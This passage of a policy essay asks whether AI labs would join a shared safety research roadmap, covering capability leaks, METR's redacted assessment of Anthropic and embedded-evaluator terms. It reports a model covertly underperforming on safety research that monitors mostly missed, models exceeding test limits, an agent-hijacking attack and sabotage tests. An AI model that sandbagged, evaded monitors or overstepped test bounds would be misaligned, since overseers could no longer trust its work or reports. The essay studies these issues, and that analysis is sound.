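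Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic promoted a competitive advantage that had more to do with capability. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* describes the company's "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from a close reading that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. If so, Anthropic's managers or their advisers apparently didn't expect that willingness to attract investors.

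### Whether customers reward safety

In the first half of 2026, the analyst firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. The firm's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that the leading measures of success were higher productivity, at 55 percent, and lower costs, at 51 percent. The firm also thinks business buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security, which are kinds of safety they can notice. But the two percentages measure what buyers hope to get from AI, not whether they would pay more, or accept a weaker model, to deal with a safer lab.

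Anthropic's sales growth could have several causes. Its revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Safety may have helped, since businesses value reliability, but Anthropic also had some of the best models. Comparing independent safety ratings with market share wouldn't separate these causes, because there are few frontier labs and they differ in many other ways.

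Many of Anthropic's customers can stop spending at any time. They could quickly punish a lab that became less safe, but they could leave just as quickly for a cheaper or less restrictive model. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether American labs will reconsider their safeguards as they face more competition from open Chinese models, which she expects to answer almost anything.

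### Staff and investors

The evidence that safety attracts staff is somewhat better, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A few months later he resigned in a public post that accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. Fortune (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's safety leaders publicly agreed with parts of the post. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

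Coxon's case supports Amodei's claim about recruits, but it also suggests that employees who join for safety can cause trouble if the company disappoints them. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's reply that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Employees who care about safety might press a lab to join a roadmap, but they might also leave if they saw the roadmap as a substitute for slowing down.

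Experts told the Associated Press that calls for caution might help AI companies appeal to investors before selling shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the company's motives, pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI evidently thought the pause would reflect well on it, so Anthropic is not the only lab competing for a reputation for caution.

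### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment in its original policy that could have required it to stop developing a model even if its competitors carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had already loosened the policy once. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released a riskier class of model without first defining the next safety level as fully as it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the next level.

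Competitors had copied the general form of Anthropic's policy, but competition still led Anthropic to withdraw the most demanding part. This is strong evidence against the race to the top as a way to spread costly restraint. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a likely vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace encourages labs to weaken them again. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

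Amodei defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi's summary. The change doesn't seem to have driven buyers or investors away. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* records that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in the month it revised the policy and at $965 billion in late May. The company was growing so fast for other reasons that these figures wouldn't reveal a small loss of trust, but nothing in them suggests that the pledge had much commercial value.

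The new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If every lab followed that rule, they could all stay at a high standard or a low one, and none would have to move first. A roadmap might help by giving them a common target, although it couldn't make anyone meet it.

Anthropic also replaced the pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against, so it was willing to publish safety plans on its own. But a lab that sets and grades its own goals can choose easy ones and grade itself generously. In a shared roadmap, experts from rival labs would argue over the targets and the progress, which would make the document more credible but less useful as advertising.

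### The November statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes the statement's opening charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses Anthropic of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that favour it.

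Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists among the signers the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. It notes that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

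Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei had already answered some of the charges in an October post. He listed safety decisions that he said had cost Anthropic far more than its critics acknowledged, and wrote that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California AI law. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken legislation in California and New York. The two accounts may concern different bills, or different stages of the same bill.

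Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* reports that the company's value fell from $1.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion on the first day of trading, still slightly above the $1.25 trillion at which investors had valued OpenAI that month. One day's price doesn't show how much the criticism mattered. But a lab with this much money depending on its reputation has a reason to join a roadmap that outsiders respect, though also a reason to avoid one that would let them track its missed targets.

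### Publishing bad results

Some labs have published embarrassing safety failures, which they would hide if they competed on safety only through advertising. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research and did not disclose this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI described it as capability research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

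Competitors could use that report to sell against OpenAI, but they could also use it to look for the same problem in their own models. It contained much of what a lab would have to supply for a red entry in a roadmap: a measured failure, the poor performance of existing monitors and an unknown cause. But OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish. A roadmap with common tests and fixed dates would give a lab less control over its bad news, so a lab that is willing to publish one failure may not be willing to report on a schedule.

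## The case that a roadmap would give away capability secrets

A capability leak occurs when safety work reveals something that helps a rival build stronger models. A lab willing to share its safety plans might still stay out of a roadmap for fear of such leaks, because its lead in capability is probably worth more than its lead in safety.

In the earlier example, the lab that led on safety gained $300 million by joining. Suppose it also earns an extra $12 billion a year because its models are the strongest. If the roadmap helped its rivals catch up on capability just over nine days sooner, the lab would lose the whole $300 million. Faster rivals might also raise the risk of a disaster, which the roadmap was supposed to lower.

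### How a safety plan could leak

A safety method may also make models more capable. The best-known case is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. People prefer competent answers, so this training made models more useful as well as better behaved. A lab that described a new technique like this in a roadmap would give up a commercial advantage.

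A dated target, like the one in the invented roadmap entry, can reveal when a lab expects a capability to arrive. Rivals that learn this may hurry their own launches or buy more computing power.

A lab that wants other labs to take a failure seriously may have to expose its training methods by explaining what it was training the model to do, how it rewarded the model and when the failure appeared. Without those details, the other labs can't tell whether the problem is general or the result of one lab's mistake.

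A published plan also reaches foreign rivals. American labs that join a roadmap get one another's forecasts in return, but a Chinese lab could read the document without contributing anything. It might avoid some experiments by learning which problems American labs expect to matter and which approaches have already failed.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence of what a lab will and won't let outsiders publish is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

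thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's training efficiency, its computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information even from METR.

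METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

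### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

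Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

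Outsiders can't tell how much each of McCandlish's two reasons mattered, because both support the same decision and a lab that cared only about profit would have redacted the same pages.

The public version still gave rivals some information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the public version listed three unreleased models, whose training runs had ended one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were working at about 12 times their normal productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier.

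Anthropic also let METR state its main conclusions. Rivals now know that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, that AI is probably the main cause and that extra computing power is not. Most roadmap entries would be about as general as these conclusions. For example, a statement that nobody can yet detect a certain kind of sabotage reveals less than a graph of training efficiency does. But the planners would need forecasts to set the roadmap's dates, and forecasts were among the things Anthropic removed.

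Anthropic seems to find it easier to show evidence of how its models misbehave. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and found the evidence generally clear. The public version had redactions too, so the difference is one of degree.

### When secrecy misleads

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

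METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

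If each lab supplied its own summary to a shared roadmap, small understatements could add up. If three labs each rounded their progress down, the roadmap's dates would be too late, and nobody outside the labs would be able to correct them.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached any conclusion on it. A lab could reasonably treat that split as a trade secret, but it would also be among the best evidence of whether a roadmap member was free-riding.

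### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to protect its research with stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the work behind the design of today's language models. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

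Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If so, the rules protected the company's reputation as well as its methods. A lab could leave a roadmap entry blank to hide a bad result and claim it was protecting capability secrets.

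Such rules may make it harder for a lab to attract and keep researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive. Staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers elsewhere and the appeal of shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, so the rules were at most one cause among several.

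Reports about other labs' publication rules are scarce, so it is hard to say whether DeepMind is typical.

### Can labs separate safety from capability?

A roadmap would be much safer to join if labs could separate safety research cleanly from capability research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on common safety benchmarks tracked general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale. Each model's capability score was a weighted combination of its benchmark scores, with the weights chosen so that the models differed as much as possible. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores.

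For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, 0 percent means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday ethical norms | 82% |
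| It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| It resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat its safeguards) written by people | −31% |
| It doesn't just tell users what they want to hear | −67% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked capability. They warned that this makes safety-washing easy, because a lab can raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

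A lab worried about leaks needs to know whether a safety method would help a rival build a stronger model. Correlations between models' capabilities and their safety scores don't answer this, because they only show whether stronger models get better safety scores. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the capabilities of the two versions.

But the correlations help show what a lab would reveal by reporting its results. If a lab published an unreleased model's score on the misconceptions test, rivals could estimate how strong the model was, because differences in capability account for about two-thirds of the variation in the ranking (0.81 squared). For the jailbreak test, the figure is only about a tenth. The biological weapons test would reveal even more than the misconceptions test, because its correlation with capability is stronger, and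 a negative correlation like this one is as informative as a positive one. A roadmap would reveal less if it set targets on tests that had almost no correlation with capability.

### Newer tests of the link

Ren and colleagues studied models such as Llama-3, which are now far behind the frontier, and mostly tested how they answered questions. Newer studies look at AI agents. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. It found almost no relation (a correlation of about 0.10) between a model's safety on this measure and its rating in a popular chatbot contest.

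In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.71 with models' general knowledge when safe and unsafe records were weighted equally, but 0.16 when the score counted only how many of the safe records a model recognised. So the same test could look like a measure of capability or of something quite separate, depending on the scoring.

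The results also depended on how many models were tested. That correlation of 0.16 across 20 models had been 0.85 across the first nine. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a roadmap committee that checked its tests only on their latest models could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

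*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalyzed Ren and colleagues' data to compare the benchmarks that had seemed unrelated to capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these also correlated little with one another. A committee therefore couldn't approve safety research as a whole and would have to check whether each proposed target would leak capability secrets.

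### Which research would leak most

No study has measured leakage by research area, so the ranking below is a judgement.

| Research area | Likely leak | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Low | A test can show that a model fails without showing anyone how to build a better one. |
| Monitoring | Low to moderate | A monitor watches a model that already exists, but a reliable one lets a lab give its agents more valuable work. |
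| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Moderate | Engineers who learn why a model goes wrong may also learn how to make it more capable, and findings about a lab's own model could expose its design. |
| Training methods | High | A rival can use them on its next model, and a method that teaches caution may also teach programming. |

An important exception in evaluation is a difficult test that a computer can score automatically, because a rival can use it to train its models as well as to check them. The planners could describe such a test without publishing its tasks, but then other labs would have to trust whoever ran it.

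The labs' own choices about what to make public fit the comparison between monitoring and training. METR's *Updates* lists public reports on exercises in which METR staff attacked the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic, in March 2026, and OpenAI, in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses. But the material Anthropic removed from the November assessment included evidence about progress in training.

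### How much rivals would learn

Labs have already published much of what a safety roadmap would contain. The two monitoring reports describe defences that don't yet work well enough, which is roughly what a red entry would record. But a lab can repair the worst faults before such a report appears, whereas a roadmap would list problems that nobody could patch. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, although METR hadn't verified this.

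Rivals also learn from each other's former employees. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures in Nolan. In June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding work, left for Anthropic and a leader of Google's Gemini models left for OpenAI within a day of each other. Such people know which experiments worked and which failed, so they can tell a rival more than a table of targets could.

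Labs try to slow the spread of knowledge through departing staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind has made some of them wait up to a year before joining a competitor. If progress has doubled in speed, a researcher's knowledge becomes about as outdated in one year as it once did in two. Foreign labs may also find it harder than American rivals to recruit these researchers, so a published roadmap could be more valuable to them.

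A bare list of problems would probably teach a rival very little. Any capable lab has already noticed that its agents cheat and that its monitors miss things. The exceptions are problems that appear only in the strongest models, because the first lab to report one also reveals that it has such a model.

A lab might benefit if all labs knew more about each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to slow down together, and in Gan's, labs that published their capability findings would stop racing. But if only one lab revealed its secrets, it would fall behind.

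### Three ways to limit the leaks

A neutral body could collect confidential answers and publish only the combined result. If four labs expect a certain capability in 6, 18, 18 and 20 months, the average is 15.5 months. A lab that answered 18 can work out that the other three average less than 15, so at least one of them must expect the capability much sooner. If the body published the median instead, it would be 18 months, and the early forecast would stay hidden.

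The early forecast may matter most, because the lab that answered six months may have seen a model that the others haven't. If that lab is right, a safety method planned for month 18 would arrive a year late. Confidential answers also keep the labs' experts from challenging each other's reasons the way experts in the chipmakers' working groups did.

The closest existing example is another METR project. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then had a say over which non-public evidence it could publish. The November assessment shows how much a company can remove this way. A body holding several labs' forecasts would also attract thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the intruders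 reached nothing sensitive.

The planners could also drop dates and tie each target to a public marker of capability. For example, a monitor might have to be ready before any released model can finish a month-long project on its own, so no lab would have to say when it expected to build such a model. But labs use their strongest models internally before they release them. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its progress hadn't generally sped up, while the internal models made the acceleration clear. A lab's own agents could therefore be doing risky work for months before a public marker showed that a monitor was needed. Outside companies would also lose the dates they need to decide when to invest, and those dates were the roadmap's main value to the chipmakers' suppliers.

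Delayed release is the simplest of the three designs. The labs would share the full plan among themselves and publish it after, say, six months, the same period as DeepMind's embargo. Foreign labs would get older information, but so would universities, governments and small safety companies, which might otherwise have started work on the unsolved problems. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year, so parts of the plan could be out of date when it was published. The delay also wouldn't hide a lab's plans from the other participating labs, which are likely to be its strongest competitors.

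### Why chipmakers worried less

The chipmakers did fear leaks at first, and one engineer's employer told her to lock her file cabinet. But much of their knowledge was going to reach their rivals anyway, because a toolmaker that improved a machine with Intel's help generally wanted to sell it to Motorola too. SEMATECH tried to stop such sales for a year, but the attempt collapsed. Rivals could eventually have learned most of the roadmap's information about future equipment from the toolmakers' salespeople.

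AI labs have no supplier that spreads training methods among them the way toolmakers spread ideas among factories through the tools they sold. Evaluators such as METR do see how several labs work. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But it keeps what it learns confidential and doesn't sell the labs a product that contains one another's ideas.

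A leaked plan was also harder for a chipmaker to use than it would be for an AI lab. A chipmaker that knew its rival's target for 2001 still had to buy the machines, build the factory and spend months raising its yield. An AI lab that learns of a better training method can try it as soon as it has spare computing power.

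## Whether the chipmakers' reasons apply to AI labs

Chipmakers wanted a public plan partly to help their toolmakers. They were also losing to Japan, paying separately to solve the same problems, and dependent on many technologies being ready at the same time. The plan was possible because they could look far ahead and agreed on how to measure progress. AI labs share some of these circumstances, but fewer than the comparison suggests.

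### Foreign competition

By 1987 Japanese firms were taking so many sales that an American chipmaker lost little by helping another. American AI labs worry about China. Amodei wrote in November that authoritarian states must not be the first to build AI, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. But the leading American labs compete mainly with one another. If Anthropic's research makes OpenAI's agents more reliable, some of the customers OpenAI gains will probably be Anthropic's.

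SEMATECH also directly addressed Japan's manufacturing advantage, but a safety roadmap wouldn't make American models cheaper or stronger than Chinese ones, except by accident. Chinese labs could read it too, although American labs would benefit if that prevented a disaster in China.

Competition from Japan pushed the chipmakers to cooperate, but foreign competition alone gives AI labs little reason to plan safety research together. The nearest equivalent for the labs is a hazard from AI that threatens all of them. However, the chipmakers had already lost their lead when they founded SEMATECH, while the labs would be acting on a forecast of harm.

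### What labs get from outsiders

AI labs do most of their safety research in-house, so they have no equivalent of the lithography machine, which no chipmaker could build for itself. But they do rely on academic groups for many of the benchmarks they use, and on government institutes to test models for dangers that need special expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

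A government can also test several labs' models in the same way. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside a lab. They found no confirmed sabotage.

Weak security at an outside tester can also cause problems for a lab, just as faulty machines did for chipmakers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its outside partners.

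### Embedded evaluators

The newest suppliers are the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September to embed in their labs. A month later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

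OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* differ a good deal between evaluators.

| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator studies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings. METR may object to redactions in public. |
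| Anthropic and SecureBio | The part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs approval to publish. |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with two public reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run. |
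| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. |

METR has better terms with Anthropic now than in its earlier study of the company's research speed, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that OpenAI's four evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI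 will choose which of its staff Apollo may interview.

OpenAI acknowledged that norms for this kind of work "have yet to be standardized". METR had proposed some in October, including private interviews with staff and disclosure of what a lab withheld. An evaluator that serves several labs would benefit from common norms, because it could train its staff once and compare results across labs. METR's four-lab pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), showed that one evaluator can do this on a small scale.

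Toolmakers spread ideas between chipmakers, but the labs are trying to stop evaluators from doing the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its architecture from evaluators because they may also work for rivals. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

A lab might also buy its supplier. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which turned it down. A sale could have left other labs without an evaluator they might have wanted to use, and a voluntary roadmap would not prevent such a sale.

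### The White House deadlines

On December 3, 2026, the White House set deadlines for the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

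The companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by the end of December, according to the statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). It is unclear from the wording whether they will publish one plan or six. Either way, it would be a schedule for installing controls, such as monitors that stop a model from entering systems it shouldn't, whereas a research roadmap would list controls that nobody yet knows how to build.

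An auditor has four weeks to prepare for this new demand. If all six companies wanted a six-person team, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 specialists, and even that might be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but METR's investigators at OpenAI also struggled with the amount of material. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

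Auditing frontier labs is also new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and research collaborations that should not be called audits.

### Whether auditors have the toolmakers' problem

Toolmakers had to guess whether chipmakers would want a machine several years later. AI auditors now know that six labs want to hire them, and by what date. They know much less about what they will have to check, because the labs are due to hire them a month before the deadline for the minimum standards.

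How much that matters depends on the kind of audit. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, distinguishes between confirming that a lab carried out its own assessment properly and testing the lab's models by independent methods. An auditor with good staff and access to the records can start on the first kind, but it needs its own tests for the second and has to decide how demanding to make them.

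Suppose an auditor tests the monitor from the invented roadmap entry by planting acts of sabotage and counting how many the monitor catches. Each realistic act costs $2,000 to design. The auditor wants to be 95 percent confident that the monitor meets its target, and the monitor catches every act in the test.

| Required catch rate | Planted acts needed, if the monitor misses none | Cost of designing them |
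|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | $58,000 |
| At least 99% | 299 | about $600,000 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | about $6 million |

An auditor that prepares for the first target will have to start again if the labs adopt the third, and one that prepares for the third may find that nobody will pay for the work. If each lab sets a different target, or defines sabotage differently, the auditor may need six sets of tests. An auditor could learn from a shared plan which failures to prepare for, how strict the targets will be, how capable the models will be by then, and that the labs will still want the work in 2028.

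Even so, an auditor risks less than a toolmaker. It invests mainly in people, who can move to another project if a lab changes its plans, whereas a toolmaker could lose hundreds of millions of dollars on a machine nobody bought. An auditor also has only six customers, so it can ask each one what it wants, as toolmakers could by 2016.

The customers' incentives differ too. A chipmaker wanted the best machine available because a poor one ruined its chips. A lab might prefer an auditor that finds few problems, since a strict one could delay a product or embarrass the company. Labs choose their own auditors, so they can act on that preference. But a lab that expects to do well has a reason to want strict common tests, because they would make its good results more credible.

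This is the chipmakers' motive that best fits the labs, and the deadlines have strengthened it. But auditors and the public would get much of the benefit, so the labs have less reason to provide the plan than the chipmakers did.

### Parts that have to be ready together

A chipmaker with a new exposure machine but no suitable photoresist couldn't print the new chips. An AI lab's safety methods rarely depend on other companies' methods in this way. A lab that invents a better monitor can install it the same day, whether or not its rivals have one.

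A lithography system missing one of its four parts would produce nothing, but a safety monitor can reduce the total risk even if one lab doesn't install it. In the earlier example of four labs, a new monitor halves each lab's 1 percent annual risk of causing a disaster. If three labs install it, the total risk falls from about 4 percent to about 2.5 percent, which is three-quarters of the reduction that all four would achieve.

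Some methods depend on each other inside a single lab. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subverting human control, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. If the last claim is false, the third is much weaker, because OpenAI might have missed attempts. A lab therefore needs its monitoring to keep up with its other defences, but it can plan for that without its rivals.

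There are exceptions. If agents from different labs start to trade or share files, the labs may need a common way to identify those agents, and it would be of little use until most labs had adopted it. Rules for an agreed slowdown would also have to take effect at several labs at about the same time.

A safety method most needs to be ready by the time a model is dangerous enough to require it. Chipmakers faced partly similar deadlines, since each generation of chips needed its own tools, but they couldn't make the chips until the tools were ready. An AI lab can still release a model when its safety method is late. Anthropic delayed its Mythos models, but it chose to. A missed date on a safety roadmap might therefore harm the public more than the lab that missed it.

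So the timing problem that made chipmakers plan together mostly doesn't exist for safety research.

### What safety research costs

SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year was too much for most of its members to pay alone. For a chipmaker with $1.5 billion in sales, it would have been 13 percent of sales, more than members typically spent on all their research.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to more than $32 billion a year. A programme with SEMATECH's annual budget, adjusted for inflation, would cost less than 2 percent of that. A leading lab could pay for such a programme if it thought the results were worth having, even though labs also spend enormous sums on computing power. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for about nine times the programme's annual budget.

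Most safety projects are far smaller. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the projects for Anthropic's fellowship programme, which trains people in safety research. Each project needs one or two people for four months and up to $15,000 a month of computing power. Even with two people at $150 an hour, a project would cost about $270,000, and a lab wouldn't join a roadmap to save a share of that.

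The need for computing power could be a better reason to share research. Some failures may appear only in the largest models, or only when agents work for days, and studying these failures takes up hardware that a lab could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model. But the roadmap wouldn't supply hardware, and labs that shared these results would reveal more about their strongest models.

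### AI agents that do safety research

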